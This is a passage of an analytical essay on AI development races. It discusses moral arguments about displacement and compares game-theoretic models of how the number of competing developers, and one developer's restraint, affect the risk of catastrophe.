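Even selfish rivals might follow a leader that knows something they don't. Andreoni's *Leadership Giving* explains why fundraisers seek one very large gift before they approach anyone else. A donor who has inspected a charity wants others to think well of it, whatever the truth, so that they will give more. Praise is therefore unconvincing, so the donor shows that the charity is good by giving more than they otherwise would. An AI developer that warns of a danger and keeps selling faces the same suspicion, since it would gain if its rivals slowed down. Delaying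 a profitable model for months is better evidence that it found a problem in testing. But rivals have reason to follow only if they believe the developer delayed the model for safety, and not because it was running late.

Finally, the formula measures activity, and some developers do more harm per unit of activity than others. If one of the three sellers with 12 units each is careful and causes 1 unit of harm per unit sold, while the other two cause 2, total harm is 12 + 48 = 60. If the careful seller withdraws, the others sell 32 units between them and cause 64 units of harm, so harm rises even though activity falls from 36 units to 32. If instead the seller that withdraws causes 2 units of harm per unit sold and the others cause 1, harm falls from 48 to 32. A safety-minded developer can use this arithmetic to justify staying in the market, but only if its own models are safer than the ones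 that would replace them, which it is badly placed to judge impartially.

### "If we do not, someone else will"

Displacement also supplies a moral excuse, which in the case of an AI developer runs as follows.

1. If this developer does not build a dangerous model, a rival will.
2. The rival's model will do at least as much harm, at least as soon.
3. So building the model does not make the outcome worse.
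4. An action is wrong only if it makes the outcome worse.
5. So building the model is not wrong, and a developer that profits from it may go ahead.

In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined an older version of this argument. He imagined a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because another applicant would otherwise take it. Glover observed that the same excuse would cover almost any wrong, even contract killing, since someone will always accept the work. But he thought the excuse was hard to refute, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences.

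In the market model, rivals never fully replace what one developer withholds, contrary to the first premise. With six sellers, total output still falls by a sixth of one seller's cut. The decision to build a particular model may be all or nothing, but the developer still can't be certain what its rivals will do. If it is 90 percent sure that one of them would build an equivalent, refusing has a 10 percent chance of preventing the harm. That may be reason enough to refuse if the harm would be catastrophic. The second premise leaves out any delay that refusing causes, which can matter a great deal to people repairing their defences.

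Even if a rival would do the same work just as quickly, refusing may have other effects. Glover pointed out that a scientist who turns down weapons research can do something useful instead, may change colleagues' minds, and can criticise such research without looking like a hypocrite. He also described spirals, in which each person's choice affects how many others make the same one, as when low turnout discourages voters at the next election. He conceded that these effects might not outweigh the needs of an obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers, and contrasted this scientist with someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. An AI developer is much more like Russell, because there are only two to four companies at the frontier.

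Derek Parfit attacked the fourth premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have been fatal, neither shooter makes the outcome worse, yet together they commit murder. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Kagan doubted that this settles what an individual should do, because it is unclear how a group's duty passes to its members or what happens when it conflicts with a member's own duty. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post, goes further and argues that if everyone else is certain to cause the harm regardless, refusing to join in achieves nothing and the fault lies with them.

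Kagan argued instead that individuals do make a difference. His example is a butcher who orders 25 more chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases change nothing, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 birds, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is one chicken. A small chance of a large harm counts for as much as a certain small harm, so shoppers can't excuse themselves by saying that the order would probably have gone in anyway.

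In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, Budolfson (2018) showed that this works only for people who know little about where the threshold lies. He describes a man who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print 25,000 the next month only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows this can be almost certain that one more purchase will not change the number printed, so its expected effect is close to zero, far below the average effect of one shirt per sale. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), another blog post, reports that the philosopher Julia Nefsky relies on the same point about buffers.

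Budolfson's objection applies fully to the misuse of any capability that an open-weight model already offers. It is weaker at the frontier, where a developer is one of a handful, can't see its rivals' unreleased models, and has no equivalent of the T-shirt seller's sales records from which to conclude that its choice won't matter.

Some harms have no threshold. Glover imagined a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, to ease their consciences, each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager would miss one bean, but all the villagers go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager, which adds up to one whole lunch. Developers are in much the same position when each takes a few days from the time defenders have to prepare.

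Every developer can also use this excuse at the same time. Two companies can each say truthfully that the other would go ahead, because each has accepted the same argument. If they could make a binding agreement to stop, that claim would be false for both.

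## Whether more developers make each one less careful: the race models

Rivals may also affect how carefully a developer builds its own AI systems. If precautions take time and speed improves a developer's chance of beating its rivals, the developer has a reason to skimp on precautions. Adding competitors makes developers less careful in several race models, but in another the danger is greatest with two competitors, and developers become more careful as others join. The results differ mainly because the models rest on different assumptions about who can cause a catastrophe and how much a small head start is worth.

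### When only the winner can cause a disaster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

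A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 another team's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping all precautions while the strongest keeps all of them. If µ is 10, that seldom works.

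Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when AI groups knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Under this assumption, all teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, the change has three effects.

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. The cut changes the result only if the team would otherwise have come second by less than ε. A given team comes second with probability 1/n, and the top two are that close with probability nε/µ, so n cancels out.
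2. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se. The gain from the cut is therefore ε × se/µ.
3. If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/n, the cut adds ε to the chance of a disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

With n teams, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. When µ and e both equal 1, the risk is 50 percent for two teams, 80 percent for five and 90 percent for ten. Adding teams doesn't change the temptation to skimp on safety, but it weakens the deterrent, because a team's own carelessness hurts it only if it wins, and a team in a large field seldom wins.

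This formula depends only on the product of enmity and the number of teams, so ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 behave like five with an enmity of 1. Making defeat less painful can therefore offset an increase in the number of teams. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. If they all pledge half of those profits to causes they value as highly as their own success, the effective enmity halves.

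### What the teams know about each other

If every team knows every capability, only the top two teams matter. Let Δ be the leader's advantage in capability. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore gives up if s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level up to Δ/e without being overtaken.

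With n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1). If µ is no greater than e, the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). When µ and e both equal 1, the risk is 67 percent for two teams, 83 percent for five and 91 percent for ten. The risk is higher than when the teams have no information, but the difference almost disappears when there are many teams.

In this version, a new competitor affects the leader's safety only if it is more capable than the current runner-up. Suppose e is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, so the leader's safety is 0.3. A newcomer at 0.5 changes nothing, but one at 0.8 cuts the leader's safety to 0.1. More teams raise the average risk because each additional team makes it more likely that the leader has a close rival.

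The result can reverse if each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1, so strong teams are more careful than weak ones. Adding teams increases the divisor, so a team of any given capability becomes less careful unless it is strong enough to stay completely safe. But the winner is now the strongest of a larger group, and a disaster can happen only if every team is fairly weak.

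With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, a team is completely safe if its capability is at least 1.5 in a field of two, or 3 in a field of five. The chance that all the teams fall short is 9 percent with two and 8 percent with five, and the best of five usually falls short by less. Going from two teams to five therefore lowers the risk of disaster from 3.0 to 1.3 percent. If µ is 1 instead, the same change raises the risk from 56 to 72 percent. With e = 0.5, five teams are safer than two only when µ is above about 3.8, where the risk is about 5 percent or less. More competitors therefore help only in races that are fairly safe to begin with, and even then no individual team becomes more careful.

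### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or beyond human level. Safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does.

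A made-up example shows why splitting a pool of resources among more firms can be so harmful. Suppose an industry has 100 units of resources. With two firms, each has 50 units, spends 40 percent on speed and has 30 units left for safety. With ten firms, each has 10 units, spends 70 percent on speed and has 3 units left for safety. The industry's total spending on speed rises from 40 to 70 units, while the winner's safety budget falls from 30 to 3. Even if the ten firms spent only 40 percent on speed, each would have just 6 units for safety, because each has to fund its own precautions. Sharing safety research could prevent some of that loss.

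However, a new developer may enlarge the pool by attracting investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI. In that case, it does not reduce its rivals' safety budgets.

The model also has a critical market size, below which a firm expects to benefit from achieving AGI. Above it, the expected value is negative, yet firms still race. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so the firm may as well try to win.

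For example, suppose safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, while a catastrophe is worth −30 to every firm. If AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, winning is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. A firm with no rivals would not build it. But if a rival will certainly build AGI with the same risk, losing is worth −9, so winning leaves the firm 7 better off than losing. With these payoffs, winning is worth less than nothing once the risk passes 25 percent. The critical market size is the number of firms at which competition pushes the risk past that point.

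Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It can also make AGI safer in a small field, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but it makes AGI more dangerous once the field is above the critical size. A plausible reason is that firms that expect to benefit from AGI want to protect that benefit, whereas firms that would rather nobody built it care mainly about not losing. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the danger in a crowded field and increase it in a small one.

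Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when one firm makes a credible commitment to caution, its rivals slow down too. This is the opposite of displacement, and it can leave all the firms better off. They suggest that even adding a competitor could help if it is a public project that puts safety before speed, because its presence could encourage private firms to be more careful. The effect of having more developers therefore depends partly on who they are.

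### Why two competitors might be the worst number

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), written a year earlier by one of the same three economists, reached a very different result. It begins with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, reportedly would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million.

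In the model, each of N developers chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and a catastrophe follows if any of them passes an unknown limit. The loosest developer therefore sets the risk for everyone, making this a weakest-link problem. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete for a prize, and looser restrictions improve a developer's chance of winning it. A developer that doesn't win gets a payoff of 0, and a catastrophe gives every developer a payoff of −1.

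A developer that is stricter than the loosest one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match the loosest, and all developers end up at the same level. This holds even if they value the prize differently, and which levels are stable depends on how much the prize is worth to the developer that values it most.

Whether that developer wants to loosen further depends on how much a small edge is worth. If x is its looseness and X is everyone else's, its chance of winning is

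p = x^α / (x^α + (N − 1)X^α)

The exponent α measures how decisive an advantage is. At α = 0 the prize is a lottery, and at a very high α the loosest developer almost always wins. When all developers are level, p is 1/N, and loosening by 1 percent raises p by about α × p × (1 − p) percentage points. Substituting 1/N for p gives

α × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) = α(N − 1)/N²

The fraction (N − 1)/N² is 0.25 for two developers, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. In a larger field each developer starts with a smaller chance of winning, so a slight edge raises that chance by less.

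The loss a developer risks by loosening hardly changes with N. A developer that triggers a catastrophe loses 1 plus its expected share of the prize, π/N, where π is the prize's value. Only the share shrinks as N grows, because, as Polborn writes, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". If π is less than 1, the drop in the gain from loosening outweighs the small drop in the loss.

If the risk rises in proportion to looseness, setting the gain equal to the cost gives

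risk / (1 − risk) = απ(N − 1)/N² ÷ (1 + π/N)

With a prize of 0.1 and a decisiveness of 30, the risk is about 42 percent for two developers, 32 percent for five and 21 percent for ten. In all three cases, competition drives the risk far above 9 percent, the most a developer with this prize would accept in exchange for certain victory. A single developer would take no risk in this example, because it would win the prize anyway.

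The formula overstates the benefit of a larger field because it rules out only small deviations. With ten developers at the 21 percent level, one that loosened its restrictions by 10 percent would raise its chance of winning from 10 to 66 percent and the risk of catastrophe by only two points. That would be worth doing even for a small prize, so the 21 percent level is not stable. Under Polborn's full condition, which covers deviations of any size, the lowest stable risks are about 42, 38 and 34 percent. Two developers are still the worst case, but going from two to four, roughly the range at today's frontier, lowers the risk only from 42 to 39 percent.

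These are also the best equilibria available. It is always an equilibrium too for every developer to be completely reckless, since none can lower the risk by being careful alone. And the comparison assumes that newcomers value the prize no more than existing developers do. A tenth developer that valued it much more could make all ten less careful.

Even where more developers make the equilibrium safer, the weakest-link rule still applies, so a developer removes no risk by being stricter than the most reckless one, however many rivals it has.

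### Where the disagreement comes from

In both Armstrong's and Polborn's models, a developer weighs a better chance of winning against a greater chance of catastrophe. The table shows how each side of this tradeoff changes with the number of developers, for Armstrong's case without information at µ = 1 and Polborn's model at α = 30.

| | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
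| **Armstrong:** added chance of winning from cutting s by 0.01 | 1 point | 1 point | 1 point |
| **Armstrong:** chance that the cut exposes the world to more danger | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| **Polborn:** added chance of winning from loosening by 1 percent | 7.5 points | 4.8 points | 2.7 points |
| **Polborn:** chance that loosening exposes the world to more danger | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As the number of developers grows, each one becomes less careful in Armstrong's model, because the expected loss from being less careful shrinks while the gain stays the same. In Polborn's model, developers become more careful because the gain shrinks and the expected loss stays nearly the same.

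The two models differ in both the contest and the source of harm. Combining Armstrong's contest with Polborn's kind of catastrophe would make the number of developers hardly matter, because a developer's gain from being less careful and the harm it risks would both stay roughly constant. Combining Polborn's contest with a disaster that only the winner could cause would make the temptation to be less careful proportional to (N − 1)/N, where N is the number of developers. This is 0.5 for two developers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten, so developers would become less careful as their number grew, but most of the change would come from the first few added.

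Polborn's assumption about harm seems more accurate for accidents inside a company, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which did not depend on OpenAI winning any market. But Polborn also assumes that ten equally lax developers are no more dangerous than one, because they all face the same unknown limit. If their failures were independent, adding developers could make the world less safe even if each developer became more careful. Two developers with a risk of 42 percent each would then carry a total risk of 66 percent, while ten with a risk of 34 percent each would carry more than 98 percent.

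### Waiting for a rival to go first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when two firms choose to release technologies that may be unsafe. Each firm can release its technology now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and decide later. If a released technology proves unsafe, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If only one firm releases early and its technology is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after its rival enters. The model has only two firms, but the paper compares the choices they make as competitors with the choices that would maximise their joint profit, which is close to comparing two developers with one.

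Suppose each technology has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. A firm that has the whole market for one period gains 1 if its technology is safe and loses 1 if it is unsafe, so a firm that alone releases early loses 0.10 on average in the first period. If private tests are perfect, the firms' combined payoff is highest when both wait. But suppose a firm that releases early keeps 90 percent of the later market instead of half. This advantage matters only if both technologies turn out to be safe.

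- If the two technologies share all their flaws, both are safe 45 percent of the time. The head start is then worth 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18, which is more than 0.10, so both firms release early.
- If their flaws are independent, both are safe only 20 percent of the time, and the head start is worth 0.08. Neither firm would go first alone. But if one expects the other to release, it will do so too, because two firms that share the market also share the first-period loss, at 0.05 each. Choi and colleagues call this the fear of missing out.
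- If an early firm keeps only 60 percent of the market, the head start is worth at most 0.045, and both firms wait.

Competition can also make firms slower. Suppose two firms' technologies share all their flaws and have a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch three quarters of unsafe technologies, and an early firm keeps 60 percent of the market. A firm that goes first alone earns 0.04 on average, while its rival watches what happens and earns 0.16. If both wait, each earns 0.07. So neither goes first, even though together they would earn 0.20 if one did and earn only 0.14 by waiting.

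Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry, judging only by the firms' profits. They find that when the harm to society is large, the public is better off if neither firm releases early, as long as the later period counts for no more than the first. With more than two developers, each might have a stronger incentive to wait because it could learn from more trials, but it would also face more rivals that might take the market first. Learning from a rival's mistake is useful only if people survive the mistake and can withdraw the product.

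### Developers that can see each other

Developers in Armstrong's and Polborn's models choose once and cannot react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms watch each other and can stop for good at any time. If each sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a definite limit. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and prefer to stop as well. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each can count on the remaining ones to stop in turn. But if firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster can also be an equilibrium. A large field may therefore be dangerous partly because it is harder to monitor.

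The level of danger matters too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can slow down and speed up again as safety research advances. The firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. In between, they may do either.

### The assumptions side by side

In Gan's model, adding developers makes each one race harder if the industry's total hazard is fixed, but may not if each newcomer adds its own hazard. The next table compares the assumptions of the other models.

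| Model | Who can cause the harm | Are resources fixed? | What a loser gets if there is no catastrophe | Effect of more developers on each one's care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, no information or public information | Only the winner | No shared pool; chance sets each team's capability | 1 − e, compared with 1 for winning | Less careful |
| Armstrong and colleagues, private information | Only the winner | As above | As above | Less careful at a given capability, but total risk can fall when µ is high |
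| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | The firm that reaches AGI first | Yes, firms divide one pool | No prize | Less careful |
| Polborn | The least restricted developer, whether or not it wins | No pool; loosening costs nothing directly | 0, compared with a prize of less than 1 | More careful beyond two |
| Choi and colleagues | Any firm that releases an unsafe technology | No pool | A smaller market share, but a free lesson from the rival's trial | Two firms may release earlier or later than they would together |

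## What one restrained developer achieves in a race

In the race models, every developer chooses its own level of care. Suppose instead that one developer decides to be careful whatever the others do. Being careful slows it down, and if it falls behind, it may lose its influence over how the race ends.

Armstrong and colleagues did not work out this case, but their model is simple enough to extend. The calculations here use the version in which no team knows anyone's capability, with µ = 2 and e = 1, so each of n teams settles on a safety level of 2/n. One team then takes full precautions while the rest stay where they were. Its extra safety, d, is 1 − 2/n. To win, it must be more capable than every rival by at least d, and the chance of that is

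(1/n) × ((µ − d)/µ)^n

If the careful team wins, there is no disaster, and if it loses, the risk is what it would have been anyway. The team therefore removes a share of the total risk equal to its chance of winning.

| Teams | Safety level of the others | Total risk before | Chance that the careful team wins | Fall in total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 33% | 19% | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 0.40 | 60% | 3.4% | 2.0 points |
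| 10 | 0.20 | 80% | 0.06% | 0.05 points |

The careful team rarely wins a crowded race, so its care rarely matters. If precautions did not slow it down, it would win as often as any other team and remove 11, 12 and 8 points. Most of the decline in the last column therefore comes from the team falling behind, and much less from its being one team among many.

A team in a large field can do more good by being less strict. With ten teams, raising its safety from 0.20 to 0.38 would remove 0.7 of a point, about fourteen times as much as raising it to 1, because the team would still win occasionally.

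The effect of one team's restraint also depends on whether its rivals know about it. A fully careful team in a field of ten is effectively out of the race. If the other nine realised this, they would behave like a field of nine and raise their safety from 0.20 to 0.22. That would lower the risk by 2.2 points, more than forty times the reduction from the team's own care.

### A race with a shared hazard

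A careful loser achieves nothing in Armstrong's model. In Gan's, every developer's research is dangerous, whoever wins, which gives restraint a better chance.

The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research, devotes another 5 percent to safety research, and uses the rest to serve customers. Slower capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new level of capability, but it also keeps the developer at each level for longer. In Gan's main case, the first effect is larger, so delay lowers the risk.

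A developer's payoff is

e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + Πp)

The first term is the chance that no catastrophe happens. H is the cumulative hazard from all N developers, and each contributes 1/N of it when they go at the same speed. The second term discounts the payoff at a monthly rate r of 0.25 percent over the T months the developer takes to finish. The last term is the value of what the developer then owns, which is a business worth B plus, with probability p, a prize worth Π.

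The prize represents commercial leadership, and arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning it but doesn't guarantee a win. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies the odds against that rival by e^κ. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a developer who arrives a year before two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

To see how fast developers go, let V be the amount by which one more month of delay would lower the hazard if everyone delayed. A developer that hurries by a month on its own adds only V/N to the hazard, because it controls only its own research. In return it gains r from finishing sooner and κ(N − 1)π/N from better odds of winning, where π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to own, Π/(Π + NB). It stops speeding up when the cost equals the gain. Multiplying both sides by N gives

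V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle because a developer accepts another month of delay only if that month removes at least this much hazard. A common rule moves all developers together, so it changes the whole hazard without changing anyone's odds, and its hurdle is just r.

With three developers and a prize worth three times B, the hurdle is 8.3 percent a month. Ordinary impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, the fact that each developer can change only a third of the hazard adds 0.5, and the contest for the prize adds the other 7.5. The hurdle is 33 times what it would be under a common rule, and it rises further with more developers.

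| | Hurdle, percent a month | Computing power spent on research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

With four or five developers, each spends everything left over from safety research. At the other extreme, the common rule nearly halts research for almost six years. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the lowest risk it could achieve would be 47 percent.

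### One developer slows down

Gan then has one of the three developers slow to the pace of the common rule, while the other two respond in their own interest. Those two cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. This 18-point drop removes about a quarter of the total risk, but it is only 27 percent of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

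Most of the 18 points come from the restrained developer itself. By Gan's formula, the risk would fall to about 61 percent if the rivals carried on at full speed, so their slowing adds only about four points. Even without displacement, one developer in three delivers less than a third of the benefit, because the other two are dangerous enough to make a catastrophe likely on their own. The lone developer achieves about 41 percent of the rule's reduction in cumulative hazard, but the first cuts in a large hazard lower the risk less than the last ones.

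When one developer adopts a milder restraint, it achieves about the same share of the risk reduction that all three would achieve together. If one developer cuts research to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so. The single developer achieves 30 percent of the joint reduction.

Gan reports this test only for three developers. The model's equations also give exact results for four and five developers and a bound for two.

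| Developers | Risk when all race | Risk when one slows to the common-rule pace | Share of the common rule's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53% | at most 21% | at least two thirds |
| 3 | 75% | 57% | 27% |
| 4 | 81% | 72% | 12% |
| 5 | 81% | 74% | 9% |

The value of one developer's restraint falls by far the most when the number of developers rises from two to three. A developer whose only rival has nearly stopped is almost sure to win the prize, so it has little reason to hurry and would cut its own research from 11 percent to about 3 percent or less. With three developers, the two that carry on still have to compete with each other. With four or five, the rivals are already at their maximum speed and stay there, so the restrained developer removes only its own part of the hazard.

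As the number of developers grows, the absolute effect of one developer's restraint shrinks much faster in a race than in the earlier calculation for small independent risks, because the danger is large and the race increases it.

### What restraint costs the developer

The figures below are each developer's payoff in a race of three, calculated by putting Gan's results back into the payoff formula. They are in multiples of B, the business that a developer keeps if it survives without winning the prize.

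| | The developer that acts alone | Each of the other two |
|---|---|---|
| All three race | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two race | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| All three keep to the common rule | 1.59 | 1.59 |
| One races at 50 percent research, two keep to the rule | 2.24 | 0.54 |

The developer that slows alone loses about a fifth of its expected value. It is more likely to survive, but its chance of winning the prize drops from a third to about 1 percent. Its rivals' expected value more than doubles, because they get the same extra safety and split the prize between them. A developer's shareholders could reasonably object to slowing alone even if they took the danger seriously.

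The bottom two rows show why Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail. All three developers would be far better off under the common rule than in the race, but any one of them could do better still by breaking it. The payoffs have the same structure as in the simple two-developer game.

These payoffs exclude harm to anyone outside the industry. A developer that cared about such harm could decide that reducing the risk by 18 points is well worth losing a fifth of its value.

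### Whether rivals slow down too

In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is large enough compared with the business each developer keeps anyway. The condition is

Π/B > N(N − 2)

With two developers, the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than 3 times B. The prize must be worth more than 8 times B with four developers and more than 15 times B with five. Below these thresholds, rivals speed up.

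When one developer slows, each rival's chance of winning rises, which has two opposing effects on how cautious the rival is. A small lead changes the odds most when a developer has about an even chance, so a rival whose chance rises from 20 to 25 percent benefits more from each month it gains. But a rival with better prospects also has more to lose in a catastrophe, and a large prize strengthens this second effect. In a crowded field, every developer starts far below even odds, so rivals become more cautious only if the prize is very large.

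Gan's main case, with three developers and a prize of exactly 3 times B, is on the boundary. In this case, rivals don't react to slight restraint by one developer. Near-total restraint slows them, because it raises their chances of winning from a third to almost a half, where the second effect is stronger. A developer hoping to lead by example would therefore have to show a lot of restraint.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful because a credible commitment in their model makes rivals slow down too. The disagreement is about how developers respond to a weaker competitor, and no data from AI development yet settle it.

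Gan's fixed speeds also rule out a rival that waits to see whether restraint lasts, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows for. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from that paper, a firm with a small lead slows to the pace of safety research while its rival catches up. If the rival then slows too, both stay safe for good. If the rival keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead and gained only a short period of safety. It ends up with 0.3396 for each unit of its current profit, against 0.3448 had it raced from the start. Both patterns of behaviour are equilibria at the same level of danger, so the value of slowing first depends on which one the rival follows.

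When the danger is higher, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the period of safety is worth more to it than the ground it loses. This is one of the few results in which a self-interested developer has reason to hold back without expecting its rival to do the same, though the leader eventually goes back to racing.

Restraint also has to be visible to rivals. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Until then, the firm that stopped loses business, and the danger continues because the other is still advancing. Each firm would therefore prefer to stop second. Faster detection makes it less damaging to stop first, but also less damaging to wait for the other firm, so a modest improvement in monitoring can undo an agreement that a large improvement would support.

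When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between building a model and deploying it, joint restraint at moderate levels of danger survives only if the lag is short, because a longer lag lets a firm build a bigger secret lead before anyone can respond. Developers create this kind of lag when they keep their strongest models internal.

### Publishing every finding

Gan finds one arrangement that ends the race without limiting anyone's speed, in which every developer publishes its capability findings as soon as it makes them. All developers then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead, and speed no longer improves the odds of winning the prize. Each developer's research also changes the whole industry's hazard and arrival date by the same fraction. A developer deciding whether to do more research therefore faces the same tradeoff as under the common rule, and the hurdle falls to r.

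Removing only the contest would have a slightly smaller effect. If the prize went to a developer chosen at random, three developers with separate, private research would still devote 0.33 percent of their computing power to that research, compared with 0.06 percent under the rule, and the risk would be 12 percent.

Real releases fall short of this ideal. A developer that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and one that keeps some research private can still pull ahead. Foreign rivals, which Gan leaves out, can read the findings too. An open-weight release is only part of what the result requires, because it need not reveal how the developer made the model. One developer also can't bring the arrangement about by itself, because if it alone published, its rivals would get its findings and keep their own private.

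The hazard in the model is loss of control over AI. Someone more worried about misuse could consider universal publication much worse, since it would give anyone with enough hardware access to every new capability.

*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals that AI Futures Project published in August 2026, includes a narrower version of the idea. It would require companies to use a minimum fraction of their computing power, perhaps eventually 25 percent, for safety research whose code and results they publish. An auditor would not have to decide whether a project was really safety work, because a company that used this allowance for capability research would fund the work alone and share the benefit with all its competitors. But companies might keep their best methods out of such projects to avoid revealing them, making the safety research less relevant, so the requirement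 would start at about 5 percent and allow exceptions.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan's main inputs are assumptions from the AI Futures Project: an 18-month takeoff period, a 75 percent risk and three companies. The project offered these figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan calls the results illustrative too.

The contest is the least secure part of the calculation. Gan assumed that racing developers devote half their computing power to research, then chose κ to produce this behaviour. The calculation can show that impatience and the shared hazard would not be enough to explain such a fast race at this level of danger, but not that real developers are in such a race. If a lead mattered half as much, three developers would devote 8 percent of their computing power to research and the risk would be 49 percent.

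Gan repeats the calibration with a 25 percent risk at full speed instead of 75 percent. The common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8 percent, a gain of 21 points instead of 69. Gan does not report what one developer would achieve in this case, but if its rivals did not react, the formula gives a risk of about 18.5 percent, a reduction of about 6.5 points. That is less than half of the 14 points one developer removes on the same assumption when the starting risk is 75 percent. However, it is 31 percent of the common rule's gain instead of 20 percent, and with three developers this share approaches a third as the starting risk falls.

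The calibration breaks down below a risk of about 12 percent, because impatience and the shared hazard then push developers past 50 percent research even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent, so the detailed results do not apply for someone who shares the typical researcher's view.

The model holds safety effort fixed, although raising it is the other form of restraint. To test the effect of more precautions, Gan raises every developer's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. Developers respond by racing faster, putting 75 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk falls by only 21 points, to 54 percent. That is still more than the 18-point fall that one developer achieves by almost stopping its research. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would fall to 4 percent. This is why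 Gan doubts that the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, will slow the race.

If each new developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, as in Gan's alternative version, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two developers, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. Five developers therefore race no harder than two, and in both cases each would spend roughly 35 percent of its computing power on research. The total risk still rises, from about 56 percent with two developers to about 87 percent with five, because more developers are adding hazards.

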